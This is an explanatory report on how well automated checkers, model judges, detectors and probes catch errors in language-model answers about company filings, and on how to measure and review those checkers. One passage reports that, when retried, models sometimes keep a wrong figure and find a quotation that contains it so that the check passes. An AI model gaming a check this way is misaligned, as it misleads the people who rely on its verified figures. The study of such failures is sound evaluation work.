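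Ten open models, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, had to give the number, the page and a word-for-word quotation. A program then checked that the answer was in the required format, that the model had seen the cited page, that the quotation appeared on that page, and that the quotation contained the number.

Depending on the model and setup, 16 to 167 of every 1,000 answers gave a wrong value for an answerable question and still passed every check. In the plain setup, where models answered once without extended reasoning, 6,237 of the ten models' answers to answerable questions passed every check, and 944 (15%) were wrong. The share of passing answers that were wrong was about 5% for the best model, Qwen3.5-9B, and 23% for Microsoft's Phi-4.

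Most of those 944 errors were in the scale or unit (57%) or came from another period or column of the right line (30%), and the rest were the wrong item altogether. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months ended 30 September 2025. Qwen3.5-9B quoted this line:

> Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145

The model answered −$2,874 million, but the correct figure was $3,145 million. The line it quoted is genuine and contains the model's number, so all four checks passed. A person who saw only this line couldn't have chosen the right number either, because it doesn't include the column headings.

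Nandula suggests making the model quote the column heading and the note on units as well, then checking that they belong to the chosen figure. The page usually had a unit note, and leaving out the 30 questions where it didn't lowers the share of scale and unit errors only from 57% to 54%.

### Why retrying added errors

In a second setup, each model answered again when its answer failed a check. The program identified the failed check but did not give the right answer. Retrying raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it could not reduce the number of wrong answers that passed, because the program retried only answers that had failed.

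Retrying failed answers can also produce wrong answers that pass the check. When a model's quotation doesn't contain its number, the model can look for the right number, or it can keep the wrong one and find a line that contains it. Across the ten models, retrying turned 204 failed answers into correct ones and 79 into wrong ones that passed. Wrong answers made up 28% of the answers that passed only after a retry, almost twice the rate for first attempts. A checker should record which answers needed a retry and treat them as less reliable.

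Extended reasoning worked better. For each of the five ranked models that offer it, fewer wrong answers passed when it was on. The table shows four of these models. Phi-4 has no reasoning mode.

| Wrong answers that passed, per 1,000 | Plain | With a retry | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 | 36 | 16 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 64 | 72 | 38 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 110 | 111 | 61 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 112 | 118 | 56 |
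| Phi-4 | 151 | 167 | – |

Reasoning made the models generate 8 to 67 times as much text. It also lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 82.7% to 74.6%, mainly because the model often reached the length limit before giving a usable answer.

### Judges that flag correct statements

A model judge can read headings and notes that a quotation check ignores, but it may also report errors that aren't there. *FinVerBench* gave models 105 sets of simplified financial statements from large American companies. A program had changed one number in each of 62 sets, and the other 43 were clean. The models worked through a checklist and decided whether each set contained an error.

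| Checker | Clean sets flagged | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5 models (5.2, 5.4 and 5.5), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.3% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.7% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 74.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.2% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.9% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
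| Program with 15 fixed rules | 0% | 51.6% |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the clean statements. Seven flagged everything, so their perfect score for catching errors doesn't show that they can tell wrong statements from clean ones. A majority vote of the fourteen would still have flagged nearly all the clean statements.

The checklist contributed to the false alarms. One check was whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets. Most companies have other current assets, such as prepaid expenses, but the simplified statements left these out. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 correctly added the three listed items to get $18.2 billion, compared this with the stated total of $35.0 billion, and reported an error. The missing $16.8 billion was in lines omitted from the simplified statement.

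Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 were real differences of this harmless kind, with correct arithmetic. A calculator wouldn't have prevented them.

The prompt doesn't explain all the false alarms, though. Claude Sonnet 4 raised none with the same checklist, while MiniMax M2.5 flagged every clean statement even without it. *FinVerBench* includes a revised prompt that warns models not to assume the visible lines account for the whole total, but it reports no results for that prompt. Anyone building a judge should test such a warning on statements known to be correct.

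Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also depended on how the test presented the numbers. Changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a table of whole millions. When the program rounded the altered numbers like the rest of the table, the model caught 79.0% of the errors (49 of 62) instead of 100%. It still flagged none of the 43 clean statements, but with so few, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%.

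The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 flagged every clean statement, which shows that a judge needs testing again after an upgrade. It doesn't show that the newer models are worse judges in general, because their reasoning settings may have differed from Sonnet 4's. For most models, the whole test took 10 to 15 minutes and cost $1 to $5.

### The same judge can be too strict or too lenient

Guan and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge on five benchmarks and compared it with their rule-based system, *FinVerify*. Four of the benchmarks have short numerical answers, and the fifth, Agent Finance Reasoning, has long answers from multi-step agents.

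| Benchmark | Correct answers the judge rejected | Correct answers *FinVerify* rejected | *FinVerify*'s abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 247 | 17 | 4 |
| FinanceBench | 22 | 6 | 17 |
| FinQA | 333 | 46 | 83 |
| TAT-QA | 338 | 13 | 39 |
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 12 | 65 | 67 |

The judge was far too strict with short answers. Only 37.7% of its verdicts were right on FinQA and 40.7% on TAT-QA, where accepting every answer would have been right 83.9% and 90.9% of the time. *FinVerify* had no extra evidence on these two benchmarks, so access to filings doesn't explain the gap between it and the judge.

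With the long answers, the judge had the opposite problem and accepted 120 of 190 wrong ones. It read the agents' working, which may have made wrong answers look well supported, though the study doesn't test this. *FinVerify* accepted only 21 of the wrong answers, but it rejected 65 of the 167 correct ones, partly because it treats omissions as errors. Guan and colleagues designed *FinVerify*'s checks around the wrong answers in this benchmark, so it may do worse on new ones.

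Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and the judge used one fixed prompt for the short answers. A stronger judge might do much better. Still, the results show that one benchmark is not enough for choosing a judge, because a judge's errors can go in the opposite direction on a different task.

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends comparing a judge's scores with human-rated examples, and having experts review them periodically when the stakes are high.

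### Judges that trust an incomplete record

An LLM judge may also stop using the evidence when it has a list to rely on. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet technical standards, which newer documents often replace. The judges had to decide whether an answer cited the right document for a given date. They received the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents and, in some tests, a line from a list of replacements.

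The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't solve the problem. When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma caught most of what the record had made it miss. But the warning also brought back false alarms about older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

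The same thing could happen with company accounts. Small corrections don't require an Item 4.02 notice, so a judge told that no such notice exists might accept the old figure even when its input includes the corrected one. Shah and colleagues didn't test filings, so this is only a reasonable guess. A simple precaution is to have a program search for notices and keep the result out of the judge's input when it compares the filings. When the record is complete, the program catches every replaced document without the judge's help.

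### Trained detectors and long documents

Instead of writing a prompt, developers can train a detector on answers marked right or wrong. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025), the main financial benchmark for such detectors, pairs questions about SEC filings with correct and deliberately wrong answers. People validated the original set.

The benchmark described in *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) tests detection in long documents. For each question, the researchers surround an excerpt of about 500 tokens with real filing text until the whole is between 2,000 and 30,000 tokens long, placing the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. Detection gets worse as the text gets longer, but training a 7-billion-parameter model on similar examples improves it substantially.

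A company blog post by Thrift (2026), *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, gives some of the scores for the short excerpts. Qwen3-30B had an F1 of 88.2 with extended reasoning and 84.8 without it, while the untrained Qwen-2.5-7B did little better than guessing. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest score, 91.6, but it also generated the test answers.

These scores may overstate how well the detectors check answers against filings, because the wrong answers in *PHANTOM* are much longer than the correct ones. Chen and colleagues compared 15,443 pairs and found that wrong answers averaged 76.5 words and correct ones 35.0. The shortest wrong answer had 28 words, while half of the correct ones had 25 or fewer. Flagging every answer of at least 28 words would therefore give an F1 of at least 80 on these pairs, without using the filings at all. A detector trained on such examples could learn to flag long answers and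 would then miss a short wrong one such as "$4,892 million".

### Detection by type of error

The errors in *PHANTOM* also vary little, since 81.3% of them misrepresent the source in some way. Chen and colleagues therefore had a model write nine kinds of wrong answers and used a second step to confirm that each was wrong. They tested a language model that was prompted, rather than trained, to detect them. The table shows six of the nine kinds.

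| Kind of error | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Invented or wrong regulation | 5.3% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong name | 17.6% |
| Unsupported conclusion | 26.4% |
| Faulty reasoning | 38.2% |

The detector caught most altered numbers but missed more than a third of the reasoning errors. Answers that differed most from the correct one were generally harder to catch than small edits. Document length made no measurable difference, unlike in *PHANTOM*. The figure for dates is uncertain because another table in the same paper shows the detector catching all of them.

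The low miss rate for numbers may not carry over to real reports. The test used deliberately altered numbers, which may appear nowhere in the filing. In ordinary use, models more often take a real number from the wrong line or column, and that error is harder to notice.

A revised prompt, which had the detector check whether an answer was wrong before classifying the error, raised overall accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%. This improvement is less impressive because about 89% of the answers were wrong, so flagging every answer would have been more accurate than the original detector. The revised detector was also given the correct answer, which a checker doesn't have in practice.

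### Reading the model's internal states

A checker can also look for signs of error inside the model that wrote the answer. As a model generates text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, used these numbers to predict whether an answer was correct:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the average, across the answer, of the lists of numbers from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The weights w and the constant b come from training on answers already marked right or wrong, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A low score means the answer is suspicious. This kind of detector is called a probe.

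Wang tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on about 6,100 questions from FinQA and 1,138 from TAT-QA. Each model answered each question once, then eight more times. Wang called the first answer confident if all eight later attempts agreed with it. On FinQA, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong, so asking a model the same question again is a poor check.

Wang measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For confident answers on FinQA, the probes scored 0.70 to 0.77. Of the signals from the models' output, such as the probability they assigned to their own words, the best single one scored 0.55 to 0.62. The next table shows the results by type of error, with several output signals combined.

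| Error in a confident answer | Share of these errors | Probe | Combined output signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Wrong item or period | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Wrong sign | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Wrong scale | 3–4% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |

The probe helped most with calculation and sign errors, and showed no consistent advantage on scale errors. The study probably undercounts scale errors, because its grading accepted answers that were off by a factor of 100 or 1,000. Most of these answers only expressed a percentage as a decimal, or the reverse. The probe kept its advantage when Wang counted the doubtful answers as errors.

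Some of the probe's score comes from superficial features of the text. A probe on an untrained copy of one model still scored about 0.63. The probes also generalized poorly. Training them on FinQA and testing them on TAT-QA, or the reverse, lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output signals.

A probe is therefore more useful for choosing which answers a person should read first than for deciding whether an answer is correct. If reviewers could read a fifth of Qwen3-8B's answers on FinQA, Wang's probe would direct them to 45% of the errors, compared with 37% if they used the model's ratings of its own answers and 20% if they chose at random. About a fifth of the answers they didn't read would still be wrong.

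The probe adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internal numbers. People who use GPT, Claude or Gemini through a company's service therefore can't use it.

### How much applies to late-2026 models

Any model can copy a real number from the wrong column, and a quotation check will pass it, but some models make this mistake more often than others. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made few binding errors on financial statements in the *NumTrace* audit, so they would probably make fewer than the small models in Filing-Evidence.

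The evidence on judges is less current. GPT-5.5 is among the newest models in these tests, and none of the studies repeats the *FinVerBench* checklist with GPT-6 or a later Claude model. In the closest newer result, from Yadav and colleagues, a GPT-6.1 Sol judge caught far more mislabelled fund figures when it was also given a description of each data field. Improving the information given to the judge is therefore likely to be worthwhile even after upgrading the model.

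The exact scores for trained detectors and probes are the least likely to carry over to other models. Llama-3.3-70B generated the answers in *PHANTOM*, and the probes have been tested only on models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Larger models may make different errors and represent them differently.

### Which checker catches which error

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. "Unclear" means the studies don't measure that error separately or don't test it on realistic mistakes. The entries for trained detectors come mainly from *FinGround*, whose trained model works alongside other checks.

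| Error | Quotation check | Recomputation from filed facts | Model judge | Trained detector | Internal-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number not in the filing | catches | catches if the fact has a tag | catches most | catches most, but misses close values | unclear |
| Wrong scale or unit | misses | catches | unclear | unclear | little help |
| Wrong period or column | misses | catches if it has the right dates | unclear | catches most | some help |
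| Wrong measure or scope | misses | catches if it has the right concept | misses many without clear labels | unclear | some help |
| Wrong formula or calculation | can't check | catches if it has the right formula | misses many | needs a separate calculation | some help |
| Figure since replaced | misses | catches if it compares filing dates | may miss it if the record is incomplete | confuses old and new figures | unclear |
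| Correct claim rejected | when the text rounds the figure | sometimes, through a wrong formula or period | often, in some tests | with hedged or restated figures | gives no verdict |

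## Measuring whether the checking works

To measure a checker, a person establishes the right verdict for a set of claims and compares it with the checker's own. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 claims and 15 of them are wrong. A checker catches 90% of the wrong claims, but it also flags (marks as contradicted) 6% of the correct ones. On average, this is the result:

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | All claims |
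|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13.5 | 59.1 | 72.6 |
| Passed | 1.5 | 925.9 | 927.4 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

The checker flags about 73 claims, and fewer than one in five of those flags is correct. Someone could still advertise it with a figure above 99%, because several different measures can be calculated from this table.

| Measure | Calculation | Here | How a useless checker gets a perfect or near-perfect score |
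|---|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate | wrong claims passed ÷ all wrong claims | 10% | flag everything |
| False-reject rate | correct claims flagged ÷ all correct claims | 6% | pass everything |
| Precision of passes | correct claims passed ÷ all claims passed | 99.8% | pass everything (98.5%) |
| Precision of flags | wrong claims flagged ÷ all claims flagged | 19% | flag one glaring error and nothing else |
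| Coverage | claims decided ÷ all claims | 100% | guess when unsure |

Precision of passes is the measure that makes the checker look best when errors are rare. A reader who accepted all 1,000 claims unchecked would be right 98.5% of the time, so the checker improves on that by 1.3 percentage points.

A checker that abstains on hard claims can report few false accepts and few false rejects, because both rates are normally calculated only on the claims it decided. Both should therefore be reported with the checker's coverage, which is the share of claims it decided, and with the share of claims that were wrong to begin with.

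### Why most flags are false alarms

The share of flags that are right depends on the share of claims that are wrong (b), the share of wrong claims the checker catches (c), and the share of correct claims it flags (f).

precision of flags = bc ÷ (bc + (1 − b)f)

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Change to the example | Claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
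| None | 73 | 19% |
| Catches all 15 wrong claims | 74 | 20% |
| Flags 1% of correct claims instead of 6% | 23 | 58% |
| 150 wrong claims instead of 15 | 186 | 73% |

Catching every error barely makes the flags more reliable, because the false rejects come from the 985 correct claims. A developer who wants people to take the flags seriously should reduce false rejects first.

The last row shows why a checker that does well in testing can do poorly in use. Benchmarks usually contain many wrong answers. When half the claims are wrong, 94% of this checker's flags are right, but only 19% are right when the claims come from a model that makes few mistakes. *VeriFin* reports the same effect with GPT-5.5, where most of the rejected answers were correct.

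A list of flagged claims with 19% precision can still save work. At three minutes a claim, reading the 73 flagged claims takes under four hours, while reading all 1,000 takes 50 hours. Readers need to know beforehand that most flags are false alarms, or they may stop looking at them.

### From claims to whole documents

People rely on whole documents, and a document with 50 claims has 50 chances of an error. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, published in November 2026, Luo, Gong and colleagues measured errors both in individual claims and in whole documents. Four agents each wrote 360 memos, one for each of 30 large American companies in each of the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. They worked only from the company's official documents for that quarter, typically the 10-K or 10-Q and the earnings release, sometimes with slides or a transcript. Each memo had to contain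 900 to 1,200 words plus a table of key figures.

A program split the 1,440 memos into 77,272 claims. It compared each claim with the same documents after checking that the company, period, measure, accounting basis, scope and unit matched. The fifth column below is calculated from the study's figures, as explained after the table.

| Agent | Claims per memo | Contradicted claims | Memos with at least one | Expected if errors were independent | Contradicted claims per affected memo |
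|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.94% | 68% | 3.02 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.56% | 47% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.28% | 43% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.11% | 47% | 1.54 |

Fewer than 2% of claims contradicted the filings, but roughly four in ten memos contained at least one such claim. Price made little difference to that share, which was 37% for GPT-5.5 and 41% for Qwen, although a GPT-5.5 memo cost about $1.50 and a Qwen memo about 4 cents by the study's estimate. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

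If every claim in a memo had the same chance p of being wrong, regardless of the others, the chance that a memo with n claims contains at least one error would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Codex, p is 402 ÷ 22,757, or 0.0177, and n is 63.2, so the formula gives 1 − 0.9823^63.2, or about 0.68. The observed share was 36.94%, just over half of that. Using an average n doesn't explain the gap, since the formula gives 55% even for 45 claims, the fewest in any Codex memo. The errors must cluster, with some memos containing several and most containing none. Luo and colleagues expected clustering, so they chose not to predict their results with this formula. Clustering matters much less for the other three agents, whose observed shares are 3 to 7 points below the calculated ones.

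Codex's contradicted claims were clustered in certain memos, partly because it repeated the same error within a memo. It had 25 memos with six or more contradicted claims, while no other agent had more than one. In about a third of its contradicted claims (132 of 402), Codex said the company had not disclosed a figure when it had. In a memo on Home Depot's fourth quarter of fiscal 2024, one failed search counted as several wrong claims because Codex wrote in three sections that comparable sales growth was "not disclosed". The earnings release gives it as 0.8%.

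Without these statements, Codex's error rate falls to 1.19%, the same as Qwen's. They are still errors, and a checker that extracts only sentences with numbers will never test them. The prompt included a sensible instruction for the agents to report missing information as not disclosed instead of guessing, but someone then has to check the figures reported as missing too.

The same formula applies to false alarms. The checker from the first example flags 6% of correct claims. If its false alarms are independent, a memo with 50 claims, all correct, has a 0.94⁵⁰, or 4.5%, chance of passing without a flag. A firm that held back every flagged memo would therefore hold back about 95% of fully correct memos of this length. To let 90% of them through, the checker could flag no more than about 0.2% of correct claims.

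### What the memo study may have missed

The contradicted claims are the best-tested part of the study. Reviewers read 200 of them, 50 from each agent, and confirmed the contradiction in 188 (94%). Most of the other 12 involved the wrong period, a different definition of the measure, or evidence too weak to contradict the claim. If such mistakes are spread evenly, correcting them would lower the share of affected memos by at most 2.5 percentage points.

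Luo and colleagues also set out to review claims that their program had labelled "verified". They sampled 500, picked out 22 that an automatic screen flagged as suspicious, and reviewed 120 more at random. The paper has placeholders such as "[X1]" and "[Y2]" where the results should be, so the study has no published false-accept rate.

That gap could change the main result. The program labelled 33,878 claims as verified and 1,063 as contradicted. Even if the reviewers had confirmed all 120 random claims, the true error rate among similar claims could be as high as 3%, by the confidence-interval method described for *VeriFin*. If 3% of the verified claims were wrong, there would be about 1,000 more errors, nearly double the number now known.

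The Home Depot memo, which the paper prints with the program's labels, contains errors that the program missed. Under "Latest Quarter Performance", the memo gives net sales of $39.7 billion, then lists sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines. These three add up to $153.2 billion, almost four times the quarter's net sales, so they must be full-year figures. The program labelled all three "partially verified". It labelled operating cash flow of $19.8 billion as verified, but that is almost certainly a full-year figure too, since it is about half of the quarter's sales.

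The memo also states that no listed driver declined, directly after reporting that decor sales fell by 0.3%. The program labelled this contradictory statement partially verified as well. It also labelled one figure inconsistently. Sales of $556.90 per square foot appear three times in the memo, and the program marked the figure as contradicted twice and as partially verified once.

One memo can't show how common such misses are. But 27% to 42% of each agent's claims are labeled "partially verified", and these could include many such misses. If those claims count as undecided, the program reached a full verdict on 61% of Codex's checkable claims and only 42% of Claude's. The published error rates also include opinions and disclaimers among the claims. Leaving these out raises Codex's rate from 1.77% to 2.2%.

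The checking is also weak on claims about later events. An investment practitioner who read memos from three of the agents found statements about events after the reporting period. Suppose a memo on the first quarter of 2023 treats a merger as complete, but the merger closed that September. The first-quarter documents don't mention the closing, so they don't contradict the claim, and the program is likely to label it "unverified", which the study doesn't count as an error.

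A claim that uses information from after the as-of date is a serious fault even if it is true, because it makes the memo useless for testing how well an agent would have analysed the company at the time. A checker can catch some of these claims by flagging any date after the as-of date. For an event without a date, it can search later filings. If the event appears only there, the writer could not have taken it from the documents supplied.

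### When the checker's own errors change the result

Zhu and colleagues show how much a faulty checker can distort a study. When they first scored Claude Opus 5.5, 70.8% of its claims passed the binding check. They then read 224 of the failures and found that 172 were mistakes by the scoring program. For example, the program had misread time periods written in ordinary words and counted refusals to answer as missing answers.

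Fixing 18 kinds of mistake in the checking program raised Claude's pass rate to 93.8%, with no change to the answers, reference values or filings. In a new sample of 78 failures, only two were caused by the program. Publishing the first result would have attributed more than four times as many failures to Claude as the corrected program found (29.2% against 6.2%).

This first round reviewed only claims that the program had failed, so it could find correct claims among them but not wrong claims that the program had passed. Corrections based on such a review tend to raise the score. The round also used only Claude's answers, which gives Claude an advantage over the other two models. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and froze the program before scoring the others.

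A second review covered both directions. For each of the three models, a financial analyst judged 60 claims that had passed every check, 60 that had failed at least one, and 20 questions the model had left unanswered. On binding, the analyst disagreed with about 5% of the program's passes and about 20% of its failures, after weighting the sample to represent all scored claims. Worked back to 1,000 claims, those rates give this table:

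| | Analyst: correct | Analyst: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program passed | 862 | 44 | 906 |
| Program failed | 19 | 75 | 94 |
| Total | 881 | 119 | 1,000 |

The 5% is the share of accepted claims that were wrong, and the 20% is the share of rejected claims that were correct. The program accepted 44 of the 119 wrong claims (37%) and rejected 19 of the 881 correct ones (2%). Both pairs of percentages describe the same errors, but the program looks too harsh by the first pair and too lenient by the second.

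The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the overall pass rate hardly changed, from 90.6% under the program to 88.0% under the analyst. The comparison between models changed more. In the reviewed sample, GPT-6 Astra and Claude had almost the same pass rate under the program, at 94.4% and 94.0%, but 89.7% and 94.4% under the analyst. With 120 claims per model, the plausible ranges overlap widely, so this difference is not evidence that Claude is better.

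The value check rejected correct claims. Of 31 sampled claims that failed it, the analyst judged 26 to be right, so miscopied numbers were even rarer than the published rates suggest.

The analyst saw labels from two language models before judging each claim, which may have influenced some decisions. Ideally, a reviewer would see only the claim and the filing.

The reference answers need testing as well. Another analyst reviewed 853 of them in an early version of the benchmark and found 33 (3.9%) to be wrong. Most of the errors were in what the number referred to, not in the number itself. Zhu and colleagues corrected all the errors found. An answer key with that error rate would be nearly useless for testing a model that makes few mistakes. If 15 of the model's claims in 1,000 are wrong and the key is wrong for another 39, most of the apparent errors are in the key.

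### A test plan

A first test of a checker could have three parts. The sizes are suggestions for a small team, and a firm with more at stake would need larger ones.

| Part | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | 200 wrong claims, 25 of each of eight kinds | false accepts |
| Clean cases | 1,000 claims that a person has confirmed, from at least 100 filings | false rejects |
| Ordinary output | 40 complete documents, about 2,000 claims | the natural error rate, coverage, and flags per document |

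Seeded errors are wrong claims that the tester writes on purpose. They are necessary because natural errors are too rare to measure the catch rate precisely. If 1,000 claims contain 15 errors and the checker catches 14, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 70% to 99%. To find 200 natural errors, a person would have to check more than 13,000 claims. If the checker catches 180 of 200 seeded errors, the range narrows to 85% to 93%.

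The seeded errors should resemble the mistakes models make. Most of these examples therefore attach a real figure to the wrong description instead of changing a digit at random:

| Kind of error | Example of a seeded claim |
|---|---|
| Scope | Gap's net sales for the third quarter of fiscal 2022 were $2.1 billion (Old Navy's) |
| Measure | Exxon Mobil had $4.89 billion of debt due within a year (long-term debt only) |
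| Year | Apple's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $391.0 billion (fiscal 2024) |
| Length of period | Gap spent $577 million on property and equipment in its third quarter (nine months) |
| Scale | JPMorgan owed an executive $0.54 million under a plan ($542) |
| Formula | Gap's adjusted operating margin was 5.9% (3.9%) |
| Replaced figure | MicroStrategy's 1999 revenue was $205.3 million (before the correction) |
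| False absence | Home Depot did not disclose its comparable sales growth (0.8%) |

Wrong and correct claims should also look alike in length, wording and rounding. Otherwise the checker may recognize the seeded errors by their style, as a detector could with the long wrong answers in *PHANTOM*. Twenty-five examples of each kind of error are enough to show whether a checker misses most errors of that kind, but too few to measure small differences.

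The set of clean claims also needs difficult examples, such as rounded figures, words like "roughly", adjusted measures, companies with unusual fiscal years, and figures that a company later restated. These caused many of the false rejects in earlier tests. If the checker flags 60 of 1,000 clean claims, its underlying false-reject rate is probably between 4.7% and 7.6%.

These ranges hold only if the claims are independent, and claims from one document usually aren't. A standard correction divides the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per document and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always right or wrong together). With 50 claims per document and a ρ of only 0.05, 1,000 claims carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. A few claims from each of many filings therefore make a better sample than many claims from a few filings.

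The tester should set aside the test claims before tuning the checker, and freeze the checker before running it on those claims. The tester has to repeat the test after a change of model, prompt or taxonomy edition, as the results for older and newer Claude models in *FinVerBench* showed.

### Reviewing what the checker passed

A person has to establish the right verdicts for the ordinary output. Reviewers can read every flagged claim (about 145 with the checker above), a random 300 of the 1,855 it passed, and some of those on which it abstained. This takes less time than reading all 2,000 claims, and it lets reviewers estimate how many errors the checker missed, which they couldn't do by reading only the flagged claims.

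The results then need weighting, because the sample contains all the flagged claims but only a sixth of the passed ones. Each passed claim in the sample stands for 1,855 ÷ 300, or about 6.2 claims. If the reviewers find one wrong claim among the 300, the best estimate is about six wrong claims among all those passed.

| Passed claims reviewed, no errors found | Highest plausible share of wrong claims |
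|---|---|
| 60 | 6.0% |
| 120 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

Even if all 300 sampled claims are correct, the checker could still have missed about 23 errors among the 1,855, nearly as many as the 27 it would catch. A random sample of this size can reveal a serious problem with passed claims but can't rule one out. The seeded errors provide the rest of the evidence.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Two people should judge part of the sample without seeing the checker's verdict or each other's, and a third can settle their disagreements. Adding a few deliberate errors to the claims the checker passed shows how many errors the reviewers miss.

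### What should go to a person

Once the checker is in use, nobody will read every claim, so the firm needs fixed rules for sending work to a person. These follow from the evidence so far:

- **Every contradicted claim.** The person decides whether the claim or the checker is wrong.
- **Every abstention on an important figure.** Revenue, profit, debt and any number in a headline or recommendation belong on this list.
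- **Claims that a company did not disclose something.** A failed search can look the same as a missing figure.
- **Events after the as-of date.** The documents supplied usually can't contradict them.
- **Claims that passed only after a retry.** In Nandula's tests, 28% of such answers were wrong.
- **The whole document, if it has several confirmed errors.** Errors cluster, so more are likely.
- **A random sample of passed claims.** This is the only one of these rules that can reveal what the checker routinely misses.

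Luo and colleagues propose sending contradicted and unverified claims back to the agent with the evidence, checking the revised text, and passing the memo to a person if problems remain after a set number of rounds. They haven't tested whether this produces fewer memos with errors. Further rounds won't help if the documents don't contain the evidence, so Luo and colleagues suggest keeping the "unverified" label in that case, with a note that the agent tried to revise the claim.

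Some systems leave all the checking to a person. According to Luo and colleagues, the example agents that Anthropic publishes for financial firms prepare drafts for a human to approve, but don't systematically check each claim against the company's documents. The reviewer then has to find perhaps one wrong claim among 50 or 60, with no indication of where to look.

### What supervisors expect

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms. Its rules don't include an acceptable error rate for generated text. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's December 2025 oversight report, explains that the rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. A firm remains responsible for supervising its business and communications and for keeping records, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

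The same chapter lists practices that firms "may want to consider", so they are suggestions, not new duties. They include testing a model's accuracy and reliability before use, logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people regularly review outputs for errors. FINRA found that the most common use of generative AI among its member firms was summarising documents and extracting information from them, so the advice is directly relevant to financial figures.

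The next report appeared on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that a quarter of member firms report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA warns that agents can compound hallucinated errors when they carry out several steps with little human validation. It suggests safeguards such as detailed activity logs, narrow access to a firm's systems and clear authority to shut an agent down. For a checker, a detailed log would have to include the filing, the fact and the formula behind each verdict.

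FINRA's Rule 2210, which governs what firms tell the public, may also change. In July, FINRA (2026) asked for comments on a proposal to modernise the rule, citing advances in generative AI as one reason. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026) calls the proposal one of the most significant updates to the review of brokers' communications in over a decade. The comment period closed on 11 September. A firm designing a review process now should build it around the existing rule and keep the approval steps easy to change.
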